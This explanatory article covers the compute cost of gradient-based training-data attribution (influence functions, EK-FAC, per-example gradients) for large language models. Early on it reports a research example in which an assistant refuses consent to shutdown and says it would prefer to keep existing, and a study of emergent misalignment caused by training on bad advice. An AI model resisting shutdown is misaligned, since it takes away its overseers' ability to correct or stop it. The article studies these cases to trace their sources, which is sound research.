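# The cost of per-example gradients in training-data attribution for large models

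## What does training-data attribution compute?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model, its training data and one behaviour, such as a sentence the model has written, and produces a score for every training example. The leading methods for large language models compute these scores from gradients. Most of them are versions of the influence function, a technique from 1970s robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017.

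*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual applications of attribution: explaining predictions, debugging models, valuing data, finding poisoned or mislabelled examples and choosing better training data. Attribution can also help trace where a language model's output came from, which the text itself seldom reveals. For example, a model that asks people not to switch it off might be splicing together passages from its training data or combining what it has learned in a new way.

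In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the training texts that had done most to make an AI assistant's reply likely. In their "shutdown" example, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and writes that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 top-scoring texts shared short strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These texts shared the reply's theme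 of wanting to go on living, though they had few words in common with it.

Grosse and colleagues concluded from this and similar cases that such role-playing probably comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. Their evidence is indirect because a larger, fine-tuned model wrote the reply, while they computed the scores for smaller models that had only been pretrained.

Attribution can also guide the removal of harmful data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. Leaving out a random 20% of the advice barely changed that figure. Leaving out the 20% with the highest influence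 scores lowered it to about 40%, and leaving out the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The effect is modest, but every example in the set was bad advice, and a standard classifier of harmful text was worse at identifying the examples that contributed most to misalignment.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training example is usually a training sequence, a limited length of text (512 tokens for Grosse and colleagues).

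At each position in a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so it rises as that probability falls, from 0.69 at one half to 4.6 at one in a hundred. The loss on the sequence is the sum of these losses over all tokens.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small step against the gradient. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on a single training example. For a model with 52 billion parameters, a full per-example gradient has 52 billion entries.

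A query is the model output or behaviour that someone wants to trace back to the training data. For a language model, it is usually a prompt and a completion, and only the completion's tokens count towards the query's loss. In the shutdown case, the completion is the assistant's refusal.

### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate how the loss on the query would change if the training set had one more or one fewer copy of a given example. Retraining would measure this change directly, but it would require a full training run for every example. The influence function replaces retraining with a calculation at the model's existing parameters.

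Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. Give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. A weight of 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and a weight of −1/N amounts to removing it. The minimum now moves a little. The distance depends on the push from z, which is ε times its gradient, and on the resistance from the rest of the data, which grows with the curvature of the average loss. The Hessian, H, holds that curvature. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. At the new minimum the push and the resistance cancel, so that, to a first approximation,

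H Δθ + ε ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and Δθ is the shift in the parameters. That shift changes the loss on a query q by about ∇L(q)ᵀ Δθ, which equals −ε ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Dropping the factor −ε leaves the influence score:

**influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)**

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. With this sign convention, a positive score means the training example is helpful. Adding a copy of it lowers the query's loss by about 1/N of the score, which makes the completion more probable, and removing it raises the loss by the same amount. A negative score means the example makes the completion less probable.

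The sign varies between papers. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) puts a minus sign in front of the same product because it describes the change in the query's loss when an example is added to the training set. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the positive form and notes that Koh and Liang's original has the opposite sign.

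A single training example usually has a small effect on a model's output. Grosse and colleagues report this effect as the change in the log-probability of the whole completion from adding one copy of the example to the training data, so a value of 1 would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare. The researchers inferred that the outputs they examined depended on many training sequences, each contributing a little, which is one reason to score many examples instead of looking for a single source.

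### A two-parameter example

The inverse Hessian can change which example ranks highest. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is q = (1, 1), so the query's loss is equally sensitive to both. Suppose also that the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the average training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The table gives the gradients of two training examples, a and b.

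| Example | Gradient | Plain dot product with q | Score with the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In a two-parameter example, the query gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1). A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product with the query gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first. If the inverse Hessian is diagonal with entries 1/4 and 1, multiplying the query gradient by it gives (0.25, 1). The dot product with this new vector is 0.5 for a and 1 for b, so b ranks first.

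Example a's gradient is twice as large as b's, but it acts on a parameter that the rest of the training data strongly constrains, so that parameter moves only half as far as the one b acts on. If the training set had 1,000 examples, adding a second copy of b would lower the query's loss by about 0.001, and adding a second copy of a would lower it by about 0.0005.

The same thing happens in real models. When Grosse and colleagues ranked training sequences for the 810-million-parameter model by plain dot products, the top sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query. When they included the Hessian, the top sequences clearly shared tokens with the query.

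### The three steps of the calculation

For a real model the Hessian is far too large to write down. With 810 million parameters it would have more than 6 × 10¹⁷ entries. Practical methods approximate it, and the calculation then falls into three steps:

1. Fit an approximation of the Hessian, once per model. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which builds the approximation from small matrices for each layer of the network and makes the inverse cheap to apply.
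2. Compute the query gradient and multiply it by the inverse Hessian, once per query. The result is the inverse-Hessian-vector product, a vector as long as the gradient.
3. Compute the gradient of each training example and take its dot product with that vector, once per training example.

Applying the inverse Hessian to the query gradients rather than the training gradients gives the same scores with much less work, because there are usually millions of training examples and only a few queries. In the two-parameter example, the vector (0.25, 1) can be reused for a, b and any other training example. Scoring a third example with gradient (1, 1) would require only computing that gradient and taking one more dot product, which gives 1.25.

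Such shortcuts still require a gradient for each training example considered. When the Hessian approximation takes little compute, these gradients become the largest part of the computation. This is why Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they think they probably missed sequences more influential than the Hal scene as a result.

### What the score approximates in a neural network

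The derivation above assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Large neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no downward curvature, and add a small positive number, the damping term, to each entry on its diagonal.

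These changes alter what the score measures. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence estimates for several small networks with the actual change in test loss when a single training example was removed and the network was retrained from scratch. For a simple network trained on images of handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.01. They also compared the estimates with the result of a local adjustment, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters and undoes the model's fit to the removed example, while penalising changes in its other predictions and large moves in its parameters. The rank correlation with this result was 0.99. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the two correlations were −0.06 and 0.76.

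An influence score for a neural network is therefore best read as an estimate of how the network responds near its trained parameters. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. But it may miss larger effects. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to fail where an example helps cause a large-scale reorganisation inside the network.

Part of the mismatch with retraining also comes from chance, since two training runs on identical data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution and study how removing a training example shifts that distribution. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this shift after long enough training. The proof does not assume that the loss has a single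 minimum.

A text can also score high without containing the information in the query. Chang and colleagues traced factual statements by a model with 8 billion parameters. BM25, a classical keyword search, was better than their gradient method at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages from the gradient method did more to raise the probability of the model's answer. Some of those passages merely reinforced common names or typical answers. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining. They removed from a training corpus every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, or every sentence supporting a certain fact, and confirmed that a model trained without those sentences lacked the corresponding ability. They then checked whether influence scores for the model trained on the full corpus picked out the removed sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on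 average, but not all of them contained the construction or supported the fact.

### Two measures of quality

The true effect of each training example is rarely known, so researchers judge attribution methods by indirect measures. Two of these recur in work on large models. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), from Park and colleagues, is the rank correlation between the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data and the outputs that the attribution scores predict for those subsets. The tail-patch score, from Chang and colleagues, is the average rise in the probability of the query's completion after one additional training step on a top-ranked example. A higher score is better on both measures, and only LDS requires retraining.

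The inverse Hessian can make a large difference to LDS outside a toy example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) scored the training data of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, using compressed gradients. Plain dot products reached an LDS of 0.058, while LoGRA, which applies an inverse Hessian to gradients compressed to the same size, reached 0.312. In the bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues, however, filtering by EK-FAC scores worked only slightly better than filtering by gradient similarity with no Hessian.

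## Why do gradients dominate the cost once the Hessian step is cheap?

Researchers long treated the inverse Hessian as the main obstacle to computing influence scores, because the standard method repeated a long calculation for every query. EK-FAC reduced that calculation to a few matrix multiplications. It did not speed up the computation of the training gradients, which can now take hundreds of times as long as the Hessian step.

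### Iterative solvers

A computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the full matrix, but each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Iterative solvers use many of these products to approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product. The standard solver for influence functions was LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which Koh and Liang found more practical than the usual alternative because each step needs only a small batch of training data.

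LiSSA starts with r equal to the query gradient, v, and repeats the update

new r = v + r − αHr,

where α is a small positive number. If r stops changing, αHr must equal v, so αr is the product being sought, H⁻¹v.

The number of steps depends on how much the loss's curvature differs between directions. In the two-parameter example, the Hessian has diagonal entries 4 and 1, the query gradient is (1, 1) and the correct product is (0.25, 1). With α = 0.2, LiSSA's estimate after two steps is (0.248, 0.488). The first entry is within 1% of its correct value, but the second is only about halfway and needs another eight steps to pass 0.9. A larger α would make the second entry converge faster, but above 0.5 the estimate of the first entry grows without limit. If the curvature in the second direction were a thousand times smaller than in the first, LiSSA would need about 2,900 steps with the same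 α to bring the second entry to 90% of its correct value.

The loss of a large network also curves steeply in some directions and very little in others, and Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps to give accurate results. Damping helps by setting a minimum curvature, but too much of it changes the answer.

LiSSA also has to start again for each new query. In small-scale tests, Grosse and colleagues ran it for as many steps as there were training examples, so a single query took at least as much computation as a gradient for every training example. Before their work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision models with 300 million parameters.

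### How EK-FAC removes the repeated steps

EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP parameters, arranged in a matrix with P rows and M columns, and its part of the query gradient has the same shape. The exact Hessian for this layer would have MP rows and MP columns. EK-FAC instead uses two much smaller matrices. An M by M matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and a P by P matrix describes how the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs vary together.

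The approximation is fitted once per model, in two runs over a body of text. The first run averages these two matrices over the text so that their eigenvectors, the directions in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector, can be computed. The second run measures the curvature along each combination of eigenvectors.

To answer a query, the algorithm rotates the query gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each entry by its curvature plus the damping term, and rotates the result back. Each rotation takes two matrix multiplications, so the calculation takes four per layer. It doesn't need to iterate until convergence, and later queries reuse the same fitted matrices.

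Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with plain dot products between gradients. They used two regression datasets, three image datasets and a language model with 810 million parameters. For each query, they scored 500 training examples and measured how well the scores correlated with the proximal Bregman response function, the local adjustment that influence functions approximate. EK-FAC and LiSSA were about equally accurate on every task and more accurate than plain dot products. Over ten queries, EK-FAC took at least an order of magnitude less time than LiSSA, even including fitting time.

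This comparison shows that the faster method lost little accuracy relative to the slower one. It does not show that either method predicts the effect of retraining, since its reference was the local adjustment. For the language model, even that reference was an approximation, which the researchers obtained by running many optimisation steps.

EK-FAC does need more memory. It stores both sets of eigenvectors and one curvature value per parameter. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, that is about four times as many numbers as the layer has parameters. For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues had to split each small matrix into two blocks to save memory. They also left out the attention layers and scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters.

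### Counting the operations

The amount of computation needed for a gradient depends on the size of the network. Passing one token through a layer with M inputs and P outputs takes MP multiplications and about as many additions, or 2MP operations. The backward pass adds two more calculations of the same size, one to get the gradient for the layer's own parameters and one to carry the derivatives back to the previous layer. The total is 6MP operations per token, or 6TMP for a sequence of T tokens.

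Adding up all the layers gives a simple rule:

**cost of a gradient pass ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which is small when sequences are short. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, it gives 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Training runs the same forward and backward passes on every example, then updates the parameters, which adds little computation. A gradient pass over the dataset therefore takes about as much compute as an epoch, or one round of training on the whole dataset. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) make the same comparison in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* and note that an epoch of language-model pretraining often costs more than $1 million. Grosse and colleagues estimated that searching a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Each query would repeat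 that computation unless queries could share the work.

Some methods, such as LoGRA (Choe et al.), compute a compressed gradient directly and can skip the product that gives the full parameter gradient. Skipping it lowers the 6 in the rule towards 4, but every example still needs a forward and a backward pass.

By the same count, the four matrix multiplications in the EK-FAC product take 4MP(M + P) operations per layer. The table compares the three calculations for training sequences of 512 tokens and a layer with M = 4,096 and P = 11,008, sizes found in models with about 7 billion parameters.

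| Calculation | Operations | For this layer | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC product | 4MP(M + P) | 2.7 × 10¹² | Once per query |
| Gradient of one training sequence | 6TMP | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | Once per training sequence |
| Dot product of the two results | 2MP | 9.0 × 10⁷ | Once per query and training sequence |

One EK-FAC product takes as much computation as the gradients of about 20 training sequences. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments. For 10 million sequences, the gradients take about 500,000 times as much computation as the product for one query. Even the products for a thousand queries would take only as much as 20,000 sequence gradients, or 0.2% of the search. A single product would matter in a much smaller search, such as one of 50 sequences.

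The dot products take even less computation. Comparing one query with one training sequence takes about 1/1,500 of the operations needed to compute that sequence's gradient, so almost all the work of scoring a sequence for a single query goes into computing its gradient.

### Measured times

Operation counts exclude the time spent moving data, so they need checking against real runs. Li and colleagues timed the two parts of the preparation separately for LoGRA and for their own method, LoRIF. Both methods compress each training gradient by projection, save the result, and then build an inverse Hessian for the compressed gradients, which is a different calculation from EK-FAC.

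LoGRA took about 68 hours on a single H200 GPU to compute and save the gradients of OLMo-3-7B on 2.2 million examples from its fine-tuning data, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens. The Hessian step took between 2 and 13.5 minutes, depending on the length of the compressed gradients. For Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples and a limit of 512 tokens, the gradients took 180 hours on two GPUs and the Hessian step took 18 minutes.

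| Model | Method | Length of compressed gradient in the largest layer | Gradients | Hessian step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 576 | 15 min | 1 s |
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 36,864 | 23.5 min | 13 min |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF | 36,864 | 16.5 min | 20 min |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF | 147,456 | 17.5–59 min | 0.5–5 h |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 2,752 | 67.5 h | 13.5 min |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 176,128 | 70 h | 2 h |
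| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,344 | 180 h | 18 min |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 86,016 | 195 h | 5 h |

The gradient times include compression and writing to disk, but these seem to add little to the total on the larger models. When Li and colleagues made LoGRA's compressed gradients for OLMo-3-7B about eight times as long, the time stayed between 67 and 68 hours, so the forward and backward passes must have taken up most of it. The total is also consistent with the operation count. If every example had reached the 1,024-token limit, the rule of six would give about 9.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Over 68 hours, that is 390 trillion per second, a realistic rate for a GPU of this kind.

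GPT-2 small is the exception, as LoRIF's Hessian step took longer than computing the gradients when the compressed gradients were long. At the most detailed setting, it took 5 hours against 59 minutes. The model is small and the dataset has only 233,000 sequences, so a gradient pass is quick. The Hessian step's time depends on the length of the compressed gradients and the number of examples, so a smaller model doesn't reduce it if that length stays the same. For LoGRA, building the matrix takes time proportional to the square of the length for every example, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube. The Hessian step can therefore still be the bottleneck for a small model with very long compressed gradients.

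Gradients still dominate the cost for large models on more recent hardware. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports timings for a 32-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. Computing, compressing and saving one example's gradient took about 0.25 seconds. Fitting the final part of the compression, which adapts it to the training gradients, took 18.4 minutes, not counting the EK-FAC fit that the method also needs. At that rate, the gradient work takes longer than the 18.4-minute fitting after about 4,500 examples, and processing the gradients of a million examples would take 69 hours.

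### The cost of fitting the Hessian

Fitting EK-FAC can itself be slow, because it also requires forward and backward passes over data. *Traceprop* (2026) counts the fit as a separate pass from the one that computes the training gradients. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues spent 7 hours fitting EK-FAC, far longer than LoGRA needed for all its gradients. They attribute part of that time to frequent data transfers between the CPU and the GPU. Scoring 487 queries with EK-FAC then took another 20 hours, because the method does not save the training gradients and has to recompute them.

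Choe and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU, and the two stages of fitting ran at 1,740 and 419 tokens per second. At those speeds, fitting on a billion tokens would take about 820 GPU-hours. They estimated that scoring 256 queries against a billion tokens would then take 11,300 GPU-hours. Memory limits allowed only four queries at a time, so the system would have to compute every training gradient 64 times.

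However, the fit does not have to use all the data, because the matrices in EK-FAC are averages over training text, which a sample can estimate. With 10 million tokens instead of a billion, the same fit would take about 8 hours. A smaller sample makes the estimate noisier, but the researcher can choose how much noise to accept, and the time needed does not have to grow with the corpus.

### Extrapolating to a pretraining corpus

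Nobody has published a gradient pass over a corpus as large as those used to train recent large models, but measured speeds allow a rough estimate of the compute it would take. Choe and colleagues found that LoGRA could compute, compress and save gradients for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 4,696 tokens per second on one A100. At that speed, a billion tokens take about 59 GPU-hours, and the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's pretraining data would take nearly 900,000.

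This last figure is extrapolated from a small run, assuming the same speed across 15,000 times as much data, and it leaves out hardware failures and storage. At the $4 per GPU-hour that Choe and colleagues give for an A100, the computation would cost about $3.5 million. It would take about 37 days on 1,000 A100s.

The total time would be shorter on newer GPUs but longer for larger models. By the rule of six, a model with 70 billion parameters needs almost nine times as many operations per token as one with 8 billion. Even if the Hessian step involved fitting EK-FAC on a billion tokens, which takes 820 GPU-hours, it would make up less than 0.1% of the total.

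### Why a better Hessian cannot remove the cost

The inverse-Hessian-vector product for a query is the same for every training example scored. A better Hessian approximation makes this vector more accurate or faster to compute, but scoring each example still requires that example's gradient.

In the two-parameter example, the shared vector is (0.25, 1). Suppose the training set contains another example whose gradient is unknown. Its score is 1 if the gradient is (4, 0) and 4 if the gradient is (0, 4). Even if we know the Hessian exactly, we can't use it to determine which score is correct.

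A few thousand sampled gradients may be enough to estimate the Hessian, which describes the average curvature of the loss, but they don't give the scores of examples outside the sample. A method that has to rank every example therefore has to compute something for each one.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts and timed several attribution methods on A100 GPUs. TRAK, the projection method of Park and colleagues, took a median of 0.33 hours with 500 candidate documents and 1.61 hours with 2,500, almost five times as long for five times as many documents. These times include loading the model and computing the scores, so they do not isolate the gradients, but they show that most of the total time grew with the number of documents.

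A faster Hessian method can save no more than the time the Hessian step takes. In the OLMo-3-7B run with the longest LoGRA gradients, that step took 13.5 minutes out of nearly 68 hours, so removing it altogether would have saved about 0.3% of the time.

Better approximations in the Hessian step can still improve accuracy. Grosse and colleagues suggest using more computation for this step because it needs so little with EK-FAC. ASTRA, a 2025 method described by Li and colleagues, returns to iterative updates but uses EK-FAC to reduce the number of updates. It may produce a better ranking, but the search still needs a gradient for each example.

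A method that needs only one forward pass per example, and no backward pass, would be only about three times as fast, because the forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token. Grosse and colleagues call this a small constant factor. By extrapolation, such a method would still take about 300,000 GPU-hours on the 15-trillion-token corpus.

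## Why is one gradient per example harder to get than one per batch?

A gradient pass takes about as many operations as an epoch of training, but ordinary training software does not produce the separate gradient for each example that attribution requires. It processes examples in batches and updates the parameters with the average gradient of each batch. The average over 32 examples does not show how much any one of them contributed.

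Storing a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015) points out that one example's gradient is as large as the model, and that this isn't a problem in training only because the software sums the gradients over the whole batch. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient in half precision (two bytes per number) takes 16 GB. Training needs room for one such gradient, whatever the batch size. Separate gradients for 32 examples would take 512 GB, more than three times the 141 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H200 GPU.

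The simplest solution is to process one example at a time, but this is slow because the backward pass is most efficient when the hardware can work on many examples in parallel (Goodfellow, 2015, *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*). *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) introduces a way to compute the gradients of a batch together. With batches of 128, it was 54 to 94 times faster than the one-at-a-time method, depending on the model.

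### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has a P × M weight matrix W. For each token t, the layer receives a vector aₜ and outputs Waₜ. The backward pass then computes gₜ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output.

The weight in row r and column c multiplies input c and adds the result to output r. Its derivative for this token is therefore entry r of gₜ times entry c of aₜ. Doing the same for every weight gives a matrix called the outer product, gₜaₜᵀ. Since the same weights act on every token, the gradient for a sequence of T tokens is the sum

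**G = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ**

For a batch, the sum runs over the tokens of all the examples. Training software computes it by stacking the vectors for every token in the batch into two large matrices and multiplying them (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Dr. Post-Training*). This multiplication adds up the contributions of all the tokens regardless of which example they belong to, so the separate gradients for each example never exist in memory.

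To keep the gradients separate, the software can do a smaller multiplication for each example. The number of operations stays the same because each token still contributes one outer product, but the GPU has to write a P by M matrix for every example. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the operation count grows at the same rate as in a normal backward pass, while the GPU has to move more data to and from memory.

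A program does not have to hold the matrices for all layers in memory at once. It can score each layer as soon as the backward pass reaches it, add the result to a running total and discard that layer's gradients. Hu and colleagues use this schedule in a method that selects fine-tuning data separately for each layer. Even so, for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the gradients of 32 examples take up 2.9 GB in half precision.

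### Storing the factors

A program can also store G more compactly by keeping the T input vectors and the T output gradients as two thin matrices, instead of multiplying the vectors and adding up the products. These matrices are the factors of the gradient. An ordinary forward and backward pass already computes them, and they are enough to reconstruct G exactly.

The full gradient has MP entries and the factors have T(M + P). For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the full gradient has 45.1 million entries. At 512 tokens the factors have 7.7 million, about a sixth as many. The factors grow with the length of the sequence, however, and the two forms take equal space when

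T = MP / (M + P),

which is about 2,985 tokens for this layer. At 8,192 tokens the factors have 124 million entries, almost three times as many as the full gradient.

The sequence length at which the factors stop saving space depends on the layer's shape. For a square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it is 2,048 tokens. With sequences of 2,500 tokens, the factors would therefore take more space than the full gradient in the square layer, but still take less in the wider one.

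### Dot products without the gradients

Attribution scores are dot products between gradients, and a program can compute these from the factors without forming either gradient. Suppose that a training example and a query each have a single token, with factors a and g for the training example and a′ and g′ for the query. Every term in the dot product of their gradients has the form (gᵣa_c)(g′ᵣa′_c), so the sum splits into two shorter dot products:

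⟨gaᵀ, g′a′ᵀ⟩ = (a · a′)(g · g′)

For example, let a = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1) for the training example, and a′ = (2, 1) and g′ = (1, 1) for the query. The training gradient is a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and both rows of the query gradient are (2, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16. The dot products of the factors are a · a′ = 4 and g · g′ = 4, and their product is also 16.

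For longer sequences, the same calculation runs over every pair of tokens, with one token from each sequence:

**⟨G, G′⟩ = Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ · a′ₛ)(gₜ · g′ₛ)**

The result is exact, and adding it up over the layers gives the dot product of the complete gradients.

### Gradient norms and ghost clipping

This method grew out of work on the norm, or length, of each example's gradient. Goodfellow wanted the norms for importance sampling, which trains more often on examples with large gradients. The squared norm is the gradient's dot product with itself, so for an example with one input vector it is the squared length of a times the squared length of g. In a layer of width p, computing this adds operations proportional to p for each example, whereas computing the separate gradient takes operations proportional to p².

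Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, also needs these norms. At each step, the software shrinks, or clips, every per-example gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, then adds up the results. Lee and Kifer observed that software can compute this sum without storing all the separate gradients. Their software finds the norms, weights each example's loss to match the clipping, and runs a second backward pass to get the sum. But it still forms the gradients of individual layers to find the norms.

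In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) computed the norm of each example's gradient without forming the gradient itself, for examples that are sequences of tokens. For an example with T tokens, their method makes two T by T tables, one of dot products between the input vectors and one of dot products between the output gradients. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and summing the results gives the squared norm of the gradient. This method, which they called ghost clipping, let them train Transformers privately with almost the same memory as ordinary training.

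For long sequences, the tables can become larger than the gradient they replace. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) therefore combined the two approaches, using the tables for a layer if 2T² is less than MP and forming the gradient otherwise. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) adopted the same rule. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the tables take less space than the gradient for sequences of up to about 4,750 tokens.

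Attribution researchers replaced the norm of one gradient with the dot product of two. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a ghost dot product and uses it to score examples during training.

### Which form takes less computation?

With the factors, comparing a training sequence with a query of the same length takes about 2T²(M + P) operations, because every pair of tokens needs one dot product of length M and one of length P. With the full form, forming the training gradient first takes 2TMP operations, and each comparison then takes 2MP. The table compares the two forms for the layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, assuming the query gradients are already in the form each comparison needs.

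| Tokens per sequence | Factor form, per query | Forming the full gradient, once | Full form takes less computation from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7.9 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 queries |
| 2,048 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 2 queries |
| 4,096 | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 1 query |

Long sequences favour the full form because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the sequence length, while the work of forming a gradient grows linearly. Large comparison batches favour it too, since the program forms each training gradient once and can then compare it with every query with little computation. According to Hu and colleagues, the factor form takes less computation for square layers only if the number of queries times the sequence length is below about half the layer's width. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about four queries of 512 tokens.

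Even when the factors are the better choice, they save a limited amount of computation. With the full form, a sequence of 512 tokens takes 13.9 × 10¹⁰ operations in this layer, two thirds of which go into running the model, which both forms require. Comparing the factors with one query instead takes 10.0 × 10¹⁰ operations, about 28% fewer.

Operation counts also leave out data movement. Gray and colleagues estimated how much data a GPU has to move to compute per-example norms with the full form and with ghost clipping. By their estimates, the full form moves less data for very long sequences at every model size. The two are roughly equal at 4,096 tokens for models with about 10 billion parameters, and the full form moves more for larger models with shorter sequences.

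### When the query has no compact factors

EK-FAC divides each entry of the rotated query gradient by its own curvature value, and the result generally no longer has the same compact factors. The training gradients can keep theirs, because the inverse Hessian has to be applied only to the query. If R is the query's inverse-Hessian-vector product for one layer, arranged as a matrix, the layer's part of the score is

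Σₜ gₜᵀRaₜ

In the single-token example, with the query gradient itself as R, multiplying R by a = (1, 2) gives (4, 4), whose dot product with g = (3, 1) is again 16. Hu and colleagues call this a per-token inner product. It takes roughly as many operations as forming the training gradient, but the program never has to store that gradient. Each additional query repeats the work, so with many queries it again takes fewer operations to form the gradient once.

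Some attribution methods rescale the training gradients to follow Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts each parameter's step according to that parameter's past gradients. This adjustment is nonlinear, so gradient dot products can no longer be computed exactly from factors. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, replaced the adjustment with a linear approximation so that they could keep using factors. Their program processed 87.85 examples per second, compared with 25.58 for a version that formed every gradient.

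### Choosing a form for each layer

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution library that makes this choice automatically. For each layer and each type of calculation, the library estimates how many operations each form needs and uses the one that needs fewer. The scores are the same either way, apart from rounding.

The library often stores original gradients as factors but stores compressed gradients directly. It can compress the factors by projection, which multiplies each one by a random matrix to shorten its vectors. If projection reduces both M and P to 64, the two forms take equal space at only 32 tokens. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the projected factors have 65,536 entries and the projected gradient has 4,096, so it is better to store the gradient.

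To test the automatic choice, Liu and colleagues computed plain dot products for Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, using one query and sequences of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was at most about 2.8% slower than the faster of the two fixed settings. Always using full gradients took 16–50% longer for sequences of up to 512 tokens, and at 32 tokens it needed 4.8 times as much memory. Always using factors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

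The library can also skip the parameter gradient that a normal backward pass computes, because the factors are enough for attribution with a fixed model. In tests on the same model, computing it anyway made attribution 7–19% slower.

### Throughput up to 110 billion parameters

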